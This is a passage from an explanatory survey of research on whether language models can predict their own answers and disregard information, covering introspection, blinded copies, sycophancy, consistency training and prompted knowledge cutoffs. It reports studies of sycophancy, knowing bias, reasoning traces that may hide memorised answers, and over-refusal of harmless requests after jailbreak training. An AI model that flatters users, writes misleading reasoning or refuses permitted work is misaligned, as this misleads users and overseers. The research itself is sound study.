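Suppose a model tells a doctor that a patient is at high risk of heart disease, and the doctor asks what would have changed its answer to low risk. The model answers that a blood pressure of 110 instead of 135 would have been enough. This is a self-generated counterfactual explanation, in which a model explains a decision by naming a change to the input that would have altered it. It is also a self-prediction, which the doctor can check by entering the patient's data in a new session with the blood pressure changed to 110. A model must also predict its own behaviour when asked what it would have decided without knowing an applicant's gender.

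Models sometimes fail when asked to alter an input so that it leads to a particular answer. In an example from *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), a model had to rewrite a maths problem so that its answer would become 25, but the correct answer to the new problem was 22.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find the smallest change to an input that would alter their own answer. In one task, models judged whether a house would sell for more than $1.5 million, given its area and how many bedrooms, bathrooms and floors it had. The researchers recorded a model's answer for each of 1,600 combinations of these features, so they knew exactly which changes would alter it.

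When the instructions didn't mention the size of the change, models usually changed far too much. OpenAI's o3 always managed to change its answer. But when it had to turn a cheaper house into an expensive one, in 46% of cases it proposed the largest house allowed, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of rooms and floors, which reveals almost nothing about the point at which o3 starts to consider a house expensive.

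When told to make the smallest change that would alter the answer, models usually changed too little. In a task about people's incomes, the share of explanations that altered the answer fell from 97% to 36%, averaged over seven models. Across all three tasks, models found the smallest sufficient change only 15% of the time.

Measuring the size of a change wasn't the main difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 70B, for example, could pick the closest of four alternatives almost perfectly. But the 30 reasoning traces that researchers read contained no explicit attempt to predict its own answer, and the model often wrote about the decision as if another model had made it. Telling it to predict itself raised the share of changes that worked only from 21% to 23%.

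Models can improve with training on an easier version of the task, in which someone else proposes the change. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used an AI agent to find odd behaviour and test what caused it. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 runs when two of its parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed them "a" and "b". They then trained models on thousands of cases like this to predict whether an edit would change their behaviour. The models improved even on types of prompt absent from the training data. The researchers do not claim that this involves introspection or privileged access, since the models may simply have learned what tends to influence language models in general.

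### Modelling oneself and being aware of oneself

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, distinguishes modelling oneself from being aware of one's own processing. A model can correctly describe itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, just because training taught it to. For Lindsey, a report shows introspective awareness only if it meets four conditions:

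1. The report is accurate.
2. It depends on the internal state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report.
3. The model does not infer the state by reading its own output.
4. The model represents the state as a state of its own, for instance as "a thought about love", and does not merely put an impulse to say "love" into words.

If the self-simulation hypothesis is right, the answer "u" can meet the first three conditions. It is accurate, it would change if the model's completion changed, and the model hasn't written anything it could infer the answer from. But the model only has to compute "Fuji" and take the second letter, without representing "Fuji" as something it would say. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel reach a similar conclusion in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026). They accept that self-simulation involves privileged access, but argue that strong introspection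 also requires the model to represent its own representations.

Lindsey tried to test awareness more directly by adding a pattern to a model's activations, such as one associated with text in capitals, and asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the layer and strength that worked best, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. They reported the injection before they had written anything from which they could have inferred it.

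Singh and colleagues object that a model might detect that something is unusual without detecting that the anomaly is in its own activations. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. The researchers couldn't run this test on Claude because nobody outside Anthropic can alter its activations, so Claude might do better.

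Part of the disagreement is about the word "introspection". *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) defines it as a system's capacity to simulate its own operations, which is close to what Singh and colleagues consider insufficient. But the paper's formal definition requires the system to have access to a nearly complete description of itself. The paper finds no evidence that current models have such access, and describes them as having only "quasi-introspection".

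### Inner states and moral status

Binder and colleagues hope that models' introspection could eventually help us find out whether they have moral status, meaning that they matter morally in their own right. We could ask a model whether it is suffering or has unmet desires. They presume that any answer today only reflects the training data. An answer based on the model's internal states would deserve more weight, much as we take people's reports of pain seriously.

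Nobody can check a model's report of suffering by running the model again. Binder and colleagues suggest that we may have to train models on questions we can check and rely on the skill carrying over to those we can't. Their own results give little reason to expect this, since training on short responses did not carry over to most other tests of self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar's results give even less, because the same training did not improve models' descriptions of their own habits, which researchers can check.

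In their study of grammar, Song and colleagues call for more carefully controlled work before anyone attributes moral status to language models. Lindsey does not try to settle whether models have subjective experience, and warns that models may make up some of the details they report about their supposed experiences. A model that correctly predicts the "u" in "Fuji" shows that it can work out what it would output, but none of these researchers treats that as evidence that it feels anything.

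## Disregarding information in the prompt: instructions, redaction and blinded copies

Telling a model to disregard an applicant's gender amounts to asking it to predict what it would decide if it didn't know the gender. Christian and Mazor compared such predictions with the answers of blinded copies, which are copies of the model that weren't given the information. They did this first for decisions about people and then for disputes in which the user is one of the parties.

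### Measuring the distance from a blinded answer

The first experiment used 65 scenarios in which someone must make a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship. "Yes" is always the answer the person would want. Combining each scenario with two genders and four races gave 520 prompts. Another 65 prompts left out race and gender and called the person "they".

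The scenarios came from a 2023 dataset by Tamkin and colleagues. A language model wrote the dataset's 9,450 prompts, and its wording varied with the people described. For instance, it described a 60-year-old military recruit as "elderly" when she was a white woman and "young" when she was a Black woman. Christian and Mazor rebuilt the prompts from templates so that two versions of a scenario differ only in race, gender and the grammar that depends on them.

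For each prompt, the response r is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". The distance from true ignorance is the average, over all 520 prompts, of

| r(race and gender stated) − r(race and gender removed) |

A response r converts to a probability by P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʳ). Suppose a blinded copy is undecided about a loan, so r is 0 and the probability of "yes" is 50%. Qwen2.5-7B had an average distance of 1.34 when the prompt stated race and gender and gave no further instruction. A shift of that size would raise the probability to 79% or lower it to 21%. A shift of 3.85, GPT-4.1's average distance, would raise it to 98% or lower it to 2%.

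Many answers don't start near 50%, though. If the blinded response is 6, the copy is already more than 99% likely to say "yes", so adding 3.85 makes no noticeable difference to an applicant. A large average distance shows that the information affects the model, but not how many decisions it reverses.

The researchers then tried four ways to remove the effect while leaving race and gender in the context. In the first three, they told the model not to discriminate, to ignore race and gender, or to say what the decision would have been if the model had not known them. In the fourth, they asked the model to rewrite the description without race and gender, supplied a correct rewrite as though the model had produced it, and told the model to imagine that it had never seen the original.

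| Condition | Distance, Qwen2.5-7B | Distance, GPT-4.1 | Average differences between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 | Present |
| "Do not discriminate" | 2.48 | 4.85 | Partly reduced |
| "Ignore" race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 | Partly reduced |
| "If you didn't know" | 5.46 | 9.24 | Partly reduced |
| Redacted text beside the original | 3.81 | 7.25 | None detected |

All four took both models further from their blinded answers. The worst was the one that asked most directly for a simulation of ignorance.

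### Less bias, greater distance

The last column of the table measures something different from the other two, which is why it seems to contradict them. If the blinded response to a scholarship application is 1, and the model gives 2 for men and 1 for women, the gap between the groups is 1 and the average distance from the blinded response is 0.5. An instruction that makes the model give 6 to everyone closes the gap but raises the average distance to 5.

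Redacting the text had a similar result. Race and gender no longer had a significant average effect, but GPT-4.1's answers were more favourable overall than when it was blind, and Qwen's were less favourable. This might satisfy an employer who cares only about equal treatment, but a model can treat groups equally without assessing applicants well, just as a bank could by approving every loan.

Averages can also hide bias in individual scenarios. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants by 0.67 logits without instructions. Asked what it would have decided without knowing race and gender, it favoured female applicants by 1.95 logits, making their odds of a "yes" about 7 times those of male applicants. Qwen slightly favoured women in the same scenario but disfavoured them when told not to discriminate. These opposite reversals partly cancel out in an average over 65 scenarios,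 although each would affect real applicants.

### How much is due to the wording?

Some of the distance may be unrelated to race or gender. Adding any sentence to a prompt can move the logits, and a sentence about discrimination might make a model's answers more favorable to everyone. The two milder instructions differ in content, yet they moved Qwen by almost exactly the same amount. The researchers also supplied the opening words of Qwen's replies, and these words differed between conditions. Under the "if you didn't know" instruction, the opening was also phrased as a hypothetical.

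Adding the same instruction to the redacted descriptions could test this. They contain no race or gender to disregard, so any change in the answers would come from the instruction's wording. Christian and Mazor report no such control, so we can't say how much of the 5.46 or the 9.24 reflects a failure to simulate ignorance.

The wording can't explain the scholarship result, however, because male and female applicants came with the same instruction. A difference between them has to come from their gender. The same reasoning exposed leakage in the Hangman players who had seen different words. The differences between groups are therefore firm evidence that the models failed to disregard what they knew, while the distances are weaker evidence. The cause matters little to someone who just wants the blinded decision, because the instructions don't produce that decision either way.

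### Asking a blinded copy

Deleting an applicant's race and gender is certain to remove their influence. A harder matter is whether a model will do the deleting itself. The researchers gave both models a tool for consulting a blinded copy, which works like this:

1. The model reads the full description and an instruction, such as to ignore race and gender.
2. It can call a tool named "run_counterfactual_simulation", which sends a prompt to a fresh run of the same model.
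3. If it makes the call, it writes the prompt, which should contain the description without race and gender.
4. The copy answers, and its answer enters the first model's context.
5. The first model gives its own answer, which may or may not agree with the copy's.

The models made little use of the tool unless the instruction asked them to set something aside.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B called the tool | GPT-4.1 called the tool |
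|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3% |
| "Do not discriminate" | 1% | 0% |
| "Ignore" race and gender | 30% | 24% |
| "If you didn't know" | 8% | 35% |

When GPT-4.1 made a call under either of the last two instructions, it never explicitly stated the person's race or gender, but its pronouns revealed the gender in 33% and 18% of calls, respectively. Qwen's pronouns did so in 78% and 65% of calls, and it sometimes stated the race or gender as well. Even under each model's best instruction, the models made no call in about two-thirds of decisions.

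Christian and Mazor therefore tested the final step separately. They wrote a correctly redacted call on the model's behalf and put either "yes" or "no" into the context as the copy's reply. They then combined the results:

P(yes) = p·a + (1 − p)·b

Here p is the probability that the copy says "yes", a is the probability that the model says "yes" after the copy has said "yes", and b is the probability that the model says "yes" after the copy has said "no". If p is 0.8, a is 0.95 and b is 0.1, the final probability is 0.76 + 0.02 = 0.78, close to the copy's 0.8.

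Both models followed the blinded copy in the great majority of cases. Their answers were closer to the blinded ones than their default answers were, and the researchers found no significant bias for or against any group. Someone else did the redacting in this test, and the results would have been worse with the models' own calls.

A blinded copy also gives auditors a record of what the model removed, what the copy answered and whether the model accepted that answer. They can see none of this when a model only reports that it ignored an applicant's gender.

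### Taking sides in a dispute

For sycophancy, the researchers put together 60 disputes over matters such as an overhanging tree or a roommate's unwashed dishes. Two paragraphs presented the same facts, one from each party's point of view. The model always saw both paragraphs, one labelled as the user's side and the other as "their side", and had to answer "You" or "Them". Swapping the labels and the order of the paragraphs gave four versions of each dispute, for 240 prompts in total.

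If only the merits counted, the roommate who wants the dishes washed at once would get the same support whether or not that roommate was the user. The researchers measured the change in support:

[support for A when A is the user] − [support for A when A is the other party]

Support here means the logit for siding with A minus the logit for siding with B. The change averaged 16.1 for Qwen and 9.3 for GPT-4.1. If the merits of a dispute are evenly balanced, a change of 9.3 means GPT-4.1 would side with the user about 99% of the time, whichever side the user was on.

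Instructions barely reduced Qwen's sycophancy, which stayed above 11 on average. Most of them reduced GPT-4.1's to between 2.5 and 6.6. But when the user asked GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic or biased in their favour, its average fell to −5.9. At that level, the user would win only about 5% of evenly balanced disputes. The extra wording can't explain this, because the same sentence appeared whichever side the user was on.

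Anyone who tries to cancel a bias without knowing its size may overcorrect. GPT-4.1 already sided against the user in a minority of the disputes before anyone told it not to be sycophantic, and pushing all its answers away from the user would make those cases worse. The people who avoided the letter P in Hangman because they had seen PAPAYA made a similar mistake.

### When models overrule the copy

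For the disputes, a blinded copy saw "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side", with the letters chosen at random. The models rarely made good tool calls on their own. Qwen almost never used the tool. GPT-4.1 used it 20–70% of the time, most often when it had no instruction about sycophancy, but it often left out information the copy needed. The researchers again supplied the copy's verdict themselves.

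Qwen followed the verdict in 85% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 79%. Christian and Mazor also give separate rates according to whom the verdict favoured. When it favoured the user, Qwen followed it 94% of the time and GPT-4.1 83%. When it favoured the other party, the rates were 89% and 76%. A model's overall rate must lie between its two separate rates if they cover the same cases. GPT-4.1's does, but Qwen's is lower than both, so Qwen's figures must contain a mistake or cover different cases, which makes GPT-4.1's the safer evidence here.

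Seeing the blinded copy's verdict made both models much less sycophantic, but some sycophancy remained under every instruction. Christian and Mazor conclude that both models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, because they sided with the user despite having an unbiased answer in their context.

A simpler explanation could be that the model's final answer depends on the whole conversation, which still includes the labels that favoured the user in the first place. GPT-4.1's rates of 83% and 76% are roughly what we would expect if the verdict added 1.4 logits to whichever side it chose and the label added 0.2 to the user's side. This explanation doesn't require the model to recognise that it is being unfair. Some of the failures to follow the verdict may also be mistakes in working out whether "Person D" is the user. Showing that the model is knowingly sycophantic would require other evidence,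 such as a reasoning trace in which it acknowledges the blinded verdict and decides to please the user anyway.

Qwen2.5 (September 2024) and GPT-4.1 (April 2025) are old models by late 2026, and both had to answer without a reasoning trace. Newer models may be less biased to begin with and better at deciding when to call a copy and what to leave out, so the sizes of these effects are unlikely to carry over to them. But any model faces the same obstacle, which is that the fact stays in its context.

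### Do anti-sycophancy instructions work elsewhere?

*SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) found that telling models not to be sycophantic generally had little effect and made some models more sycophantic. Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus improved most, but both remained somewhat sycophantic.

Instructions seem to help even less when the user keeps challenging the model's answers. *TRUTH DECAY* (Liu, Akalin and colleagues, 2025) used simulated users to challenge three small or mid-sized models repeatedly. After seven rounds of negative feedback, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on difficult exam questions was 5.1% without an instruction and 4.7% with an instruction not to agree with statements just because the user made them.

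However, *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) found that asking for an independent judgement tended to reduce sycophancy in nine open models. It presented each situation in eight ways, for example with the user sounding confident, distressed or eager for reassurance. Distress and reassurance-seeking often made the models more sycophantic.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the tests are scored. One of Huang and colleagues' datasets consists of posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A model counts as sycophantic if it sides with the writer, so one that condemned every user would get a perfect score, and GPT-4.1's overcorrection would look like success. The disputes reveal the overcorrection because each party takes a turn as the user.

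### Putting the user's view in the third person

An opinion may influence a model less if it is attributed to someone other than the user. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models of similar size on multiple-choice exam questions preceded by a wrong opinion. When the prompt said "I believe the right answer is B", the models chose the user's wrong answer 64% of the time on average. They consistently agreed less when "I believe" was changed to "They believe". The first-person wording also changed the models' activations more, especially in the last layers.

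*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that rates like these mix how far an opinion shifts a model with how far ahead the model's original answer was. An opinion that shifts the margin by 3 logits will overturn an answer that leads by 2 but not one that leads by 4. A model can therefore switch answers less often than another simply because its better knowledge of the subject gives its original answers a larger lead.

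More recent models benefit less from the change of person. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on debatable questions about topics such as hobbies, relationships and health. Two models graded the replies for sycophancy, and a statistical model placed each condition on a scale where lower means less sycophantic. Rewriting "I believe" as "the user believes" lowered the score from 1.42 to 1.19, while asking the model not to be sycophantic lowered it to 0.73.

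The small effect may be due to the wording. "The user believes" changes the grammar but still attributes the opinion to the person the model is answering, whereas "they believe" attributes it to strangers.

Turning the claim into a question removes the opinion. For example, "Al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta" becomes "Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?" Dubois and colleagues tried this in two ways and compared both with a control prompt of the same form but with no rewriting.

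| Treatment of the user's claim | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| Control | 1.13 |
| Instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The model rewrites the claim as a question, then answers | 0.16 |
| One model rewrites it, and another sees only the question | −0.55 |

The last arrangement is very close to a blinded copy, because the model that answers doesn't see what the user believes. As with SimToM, splitting the two steps between separate prompts worked better than combining them in one. Some of the improvement probably comes from the task itself, since a neutral question contains no view to agree with.

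Attributing a claim to a third party can also backfire. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 21 ways of presenting an opinion on 14 open models and about 42,000 factual questions. The most harmful was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", which lowered average accuracy by 29 percentage points when X was wrong. "An expert in this area said the answer is X" was second, at 16 points. The user's claims to expertise made little difference. Attributing an opinion to someone else seems to help only if that person doesn't sound better informed.

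It is unclear why third-person wording helps. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) put survey questions in the third person when models stood in for human respondents, to discourage answers that merely sound respectable. The rewording helped on most questions, and the paper offers three explanations that its experiment could not separate. The prompt may seem less like an evaluation, the model may no longer be tailoring its own opinion to please the user, or it may switch from playing one respondent to predicting how people answer.

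### Training a model to answer as if blind

Calling a blinded copy for every decision takes time and computation. Consistency training uses the copy only during training, to teach the model to give the same answer as the copy even when the unwanted information is present.

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the method for language models. They first let GPT-3.5 answer a question normally, with its reasoning. They then added a cue to the question, such as a user's suggestion that the answer is B, and trained the model to produce the original reasoning and answer anyway. The training minimises

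L = − Σₜ log P( yₜ | question with cue, y₁ … yₜ₋₁ )

where y is the text that the model wrote for the question without the cue. The loss is low when the model finds its own blinded answer likely despite having seen the cue. Nobody has to know whether the answer is correct.

The researchers measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt contained a cue. For users' suggestions, this rate fell from 23% to 3% on new types of question. For eight other kinds of cue, which the model had not seen in training, it fell from 43% to 27%. Training on the same model's answers without any cues reduced these rates only to 16% and 38%, so most of the improvement came from learning to disregard the cue. The method hardly affected the model's preference for answers in certain positions in a list. Chua and colleagues suggest that this is because no particular piece of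 text causes that bias that the model could learn to ignore.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, added a version that works on activations. It minimises the average over layers and tokens of

‖ h(with cue) − h₀(without cue) ‖²

where h stands for the activations of the model in training and h₀ for those of the original model. The comparison covers only the text that follows the cue, where the two prompts match. The table shows how often models resisted a user's wrong suggestion.

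| Model | Before training | Trained on answers | Trained on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

These models' accuracy on ordinary exam questions changed by at most 2.5 points. It matters that the training answers come from the model itself, because when Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on old answers from GPT-3.5 instead, its exam accuracy fell from 90% to 66%. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a later variant with the same pairing, in which the teacher sees the plain question and the student also sees the user's wrong suggestion.

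A model can also learn to disregard too much. Irpan and colleagues applied the method to jailbreaks, which disguise harmful requests to get a model to comply. Training on answers cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks against Gemini from 68% to 3%. But Gemini also answered fewer harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, down from 98% to 73%.

### What the training leaves in place

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four kinds of consistency training on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. All four made the models less likely to follow both wrong and correct suggestions. On questions the models got wrong on their own, a correct suggestion lost about as much influence as a wrong one.

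This follows from the objective, because a blinded copy hasn't seen the suggestion and its answer can't depend on whether the suggestion is right. The suggestion was correct in 239 of the 1,213 training examples, but the model was still trained to reproduce its own unaided answer, which often disagreed with the suggestion. Changing the training answers to account for whether the suggestion was correct mostly weakened the whole effect.

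The trained models weren't fully blind to the suggestions, either. During training, every suggestion came before the question. When the researchers moved it to the end of the prompt, the two methods that train activations or attention removed less than a tenth of the wrong answers it caused. The models also still used the attention heads that carry a suggestion to the answer. Giving these heads the activations they would have had without the suggestion corrected 60–91% of the remaining errors, while doing the same to random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Unlike a blinded copy, which never receives the suggestion, a model trained this way seems to give it less weight in familiar positions.

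The result also depends on the quality of the unaided answer. Consistency training can make a model consistently wrong, and Gupta and colleagues cite experiments in which it made already sycophantic models more sycophantic. Using a blinded copy has the same weakness, because it removes the effect of an applicant's gender but would not remove a prejudice against people with gaps in their employment.

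### When the information matters

Blinding is right only if the information should make no difference. Haemoglobin levels that are normal for a woman can be low for a man, so a model reading a blood test needs to know the patient's sex. The original dataset also varied people's ages, but Christian and Mazor dropped age because they could not separate unfair discrimination from legitimate or even compulsory distinctions. The US military, for example, has age limits for recruits, so a model blind to age would approve people the military can't legally enlist.

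They also acknowledge that knowing a fact can sometimes make a decision fairer. Whoever redacts the prompt has to decide whether that is the case before the copy answers, because the copy cannot detect that something important is missing.

Users' opinions are often useful too. In the tests by Seo and colleagues, every model was most accurate when the user offered a correct opinion. Without any opinion, the models were right about 57% of the time. A correct opinion led them to the right answer on 53% of the questions they had gotten wrong, and a wrong opinion misled them on 20% of the questions they had gotten right. Based on these averages, and allowing for the few cases where an opinion had the opposite effect, a user who was right half the time would raise accuracy by six or seven points, while a user who was right less than about a quarter of the time would lower it. This rough estimate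 suggests that hiding all opinions from these models would often make their answers worse.

Ideally, a model would follow an opinion when it is probably right and resist it otherwise. Larger models in the study resisted wrong opinions better but did not consistently use correct ones better. Gupta and colleagues point to a more promising approach by Qian Wang and colleagues, who trained models with suggestions that were correct half the time and rewarded them for the right answer in both cases. Those models still performed well when the suggestion was correct. But this training needs questions with known answers. Consistency training doesn't need them, which was part of its appeal.

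## Disregarding knowledge learned in training: the model as it would have been at an earlier date

A blinded copy has the same weights as the original, so it retains what the original learned in training, such as who won the 2024 US presidential election. This is a problem for researchers who want to measure how well a model forecasts. Questions about the future may take years to resolve. Past events would provide thousands of questions with known answers, but those answers may be in the model's training data.

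Many researchers use a prompted cutoff, an instruction to use only knowledge from before a certain date. If the instruction worked, the model would make the same forecast as if its training had ended on that date. Nobody can run that less-informed version of the model to check. Economists use the term look-ahead bias for cases where later knowledge improves a forecast that is supposed to come from an earlier date.

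### Testing the instruction

Researchers usually grade yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier score:

B = (p − y)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave a probability of 0.45 that Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by January 1, 2025. They did, so its score was (0.45 − 1)², or about 0.30. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

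In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this score to compare simulated ignorance with true ignorance. They gave nine models 477 questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' training cutoffs, the dates at which their training text ends, ran from April 2024 to January 2025. The outcomes of 201 questions were settled before the earliest cutoff, so every model had probably seen them. The other 276 were settled after the latest cutoff, so no model should have seen those.

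The researchers asked each question in four ways, with or without a request to reason step by step, and with or without an instruction to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. With the instruction, the models had to simulate ignorance on the earlier questions and were truly ignorant on the later ones. The gap between the two is

Δ = (average Brier score on later questions) − (average Brier score on earlier questions)

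The instruction closed only 48% of the gap that existed without it, whereas Δ would be close to zero if models behaved as though they didn't know the outcomes. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91% of the gap, and worst on politics, where it closed 33%. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress.

The table shows the gap that remained with the instruction in place.

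| Models | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Three reasoning models | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Six other models | 0.064 | 0.067 |

Reasoning made no improvement here, although the reasoning traces appeared to follow the instruction. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the traces, and it found no reference to later events in more than 98% of them. Its verdicts agreed with those of human checkers in 94% of a small sample. In one trace, Gemini 2.5 Pro considered whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by the start of 2024. It used past wars to set a rough starting estimate of 10–20%, then answered 4%. The trace doesn't show whether the lower number came from sound judgement or from knowledge of the outcome stored in the model's weights.

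Li and colleagues attribute the larger gaps of reasoning models to their training, which rewards both correct answers and well-behaved reasoning traces. A model trained this way might learn to write an innocent-looking argument for an answer it already has. Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the evidence comes from only three reasoning models, which may simply have memorized more outcomes.

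### Are the later questions harder?

The comparison would be invalid if the later questions were simply harder. To check this, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions settled in the last quarter of 2024, after GPT-5.1's cutoff (September 2024) but before DeepSeek-V3.2's, which they put at the turn of the year. DeepSeek, which could have seen the outcomes, scored 0.136 (lower is better), and GPT-5.1, which could not, scored 0.204. On questions later than both cutoffs, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 against 0.21), so it doesn't seem to be the better forecaster in general.

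This makes it unlikely that difficulty explains everything, but comparing two models isn't enough to tell how much of the gap is leakage. Besides having different cutoffs, the models come from different companies, and the study classes GPT-5.1 as a reasoning model and DeepSeek-V3.2 as an ordinary one. DeepSeek may also have benefited from training on news from that autumn that didn't include the outcomes. Using that news would still violate the instruction to use nothing from after 2022, but it would be a different failure from recalling the answer.

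Two other checks support the reply. First, each model's scores worsened sharply at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek. Second, human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, based on their predictions in the first two weeks of each question. Li and colleagues compare this difference of 0.011 with a gap of 0.13 for the models. The 0.13 appears to be the gap without the cutoff instruction, but even the gaps in the table that remain with the instruction are at least five times the human one.

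The study counts the question about Israel and Lebanon as later than Gemini's January 2025 cutoff, although the ceasefire came in November 2024. Errors like this would let leakage improve the scores on "later" questions too, making the measured gap between earlier and later questions too small.

### Which knowledge an instruction suppresses

Prompted cutoffs work better on some kinds of knowledge than on others. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested them on facts, word meanings and causally related events, using DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o. For facts and causally related events, the prompt succeeded if it made the model switch from the present-day answer to the earlier one. For word meanings, it succeeded if it moved the model's definition closer to the old meaning.

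| Kind of knowledge | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | With a cutoff in 2022, the US president is Joe Biden | 82.5% |
| Word meanings | With a cutoff in 2010, "TikTok" is the sound of a clock | 70.0% |
| Causally related events | With a cutoff in 2018, the Tokyo Olympics will be in 2020 | 19.2% |

The pandemic delayed the Tokyo Olympics until 2021. The question doesn't mention the pandemic, so the model has to identify that the date it learned in training depends on an event it is supposed to disregard. Most forecasting questions are more like this one than like a question about who is president.

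Reasoning models did much better on the causal questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 71% and OpenAI's o3 on about 51%, compared with less than 21% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. The two tests reward different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Li and colleagues. A model that knows the Games took place in 2021 can work out why and choose the other option. This uses the forbidden knowledge to decide what to avoid, as some of the Hangman players did, but it doesn't produce an honest probability for an election.

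Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, improved the results with two short additions to the prompt. The model first restates its cutoff in a sentence, then recalls facts that were available by then and relevant to the question, along with their dates. On a filtered set of Gao and colleagues' causal questions, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 66.4% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 39.0% to 58.6%. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step lowered its success rate to 25.1%, perhaps because open-ended reasoning led it to recall later events.

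The researchers also asked Llama whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event. The additions raised its average success from 72.0% to 89.5%. But the correct answer was always "No", so a model could get a perfect score by giving that answer every time. These results show better control over which answer a model chooses, but it is still unclear whether the same prompts would close the gap in Brier scores.

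A model can't obey a cutoff unless it knows when events happened. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman asked models to put US presidents in order. GPT-4.1 ordered lists of ten perfectly only 36% of the time and never ordered a list of 30 perfectly, but GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were perfect when allowed enough reasoning. A poor grasp of chronology may explain some failures of non-reasoning models, but it does little to explain why reasoning models had the larger gaps in Li and colleagues' test.

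*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes using a separate program to check the date of each claim in a forecast, then building the answer only from claims that pass. This lowers accuracy most on tasks where the model relied on later information.

### Growth figures and interest rates

This matters to economists because they often test a forecasting method on past data before using it to make financial or policy decisions. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked for US economic growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023. They scored each answer on whether it fell on the same side of 2.5% as the actual figure.

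| Where the instruction appeared | Accuracy up to 2010 | Accuracy from 2011 | Answers and refusals from 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 97.6% | 98.0% | 50 answers, 1 refusal |
| User's message only | 98.8% | 66.7% | 18 answers, 32 refusals |
| Both | 97.6% | 69.2% | 13 answers, 38 refusals |

The near-equal accuracy in the first row is striking because GPT-4o scored only 40% on quarters after its real cutoff. But this similarity occurred only when the instruction was in the system prompt (where developers put standing instructions) and not in the user's message. When the user's message contained the instruction, GPT-4o mostly refused to answer, which is arguably what an obedient model should do. It gave too few answers for us to conclude much from their accuracy.

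In another test, the researchers asked GPT-4o for the daily closing level of the S&P 500 share index and told it to use nothing from after the previous day. Its average error was 0.81%, but the index seldom moves far in a day, so a forecaster who followed the instruction and remembered the previous day's level could also come close. A better test is whether GPT-4o got the direction of the change right, which it did 69.6% of the time with the instruction and 80.6% without it, compared with 42.2% on days after its real cutoff.

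Lopez-Lira and colleagues also argue that a prompted cutoff could never be trusted, even if accuracy fell as it should. Suppose GPT-4o is told to use nothing from after 2010 and correctly predicts growth in 2015. It may have reasoned well from older data or remembered the figure. If it is wrong, it may have made a real mistake or played the part of someone who doesn't know. The researchers prove that, without further assumptions, no collection of such answers can determine what the same model would have said if its training had stopped in 2010.

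The proof concerns how the less-informed model would have answered a particular question. Researchers can still detect leakage on average if they have something to compare the answers with, as Li and colleagues did with later questions. But they can't use the comparison to correct a particular forecast.

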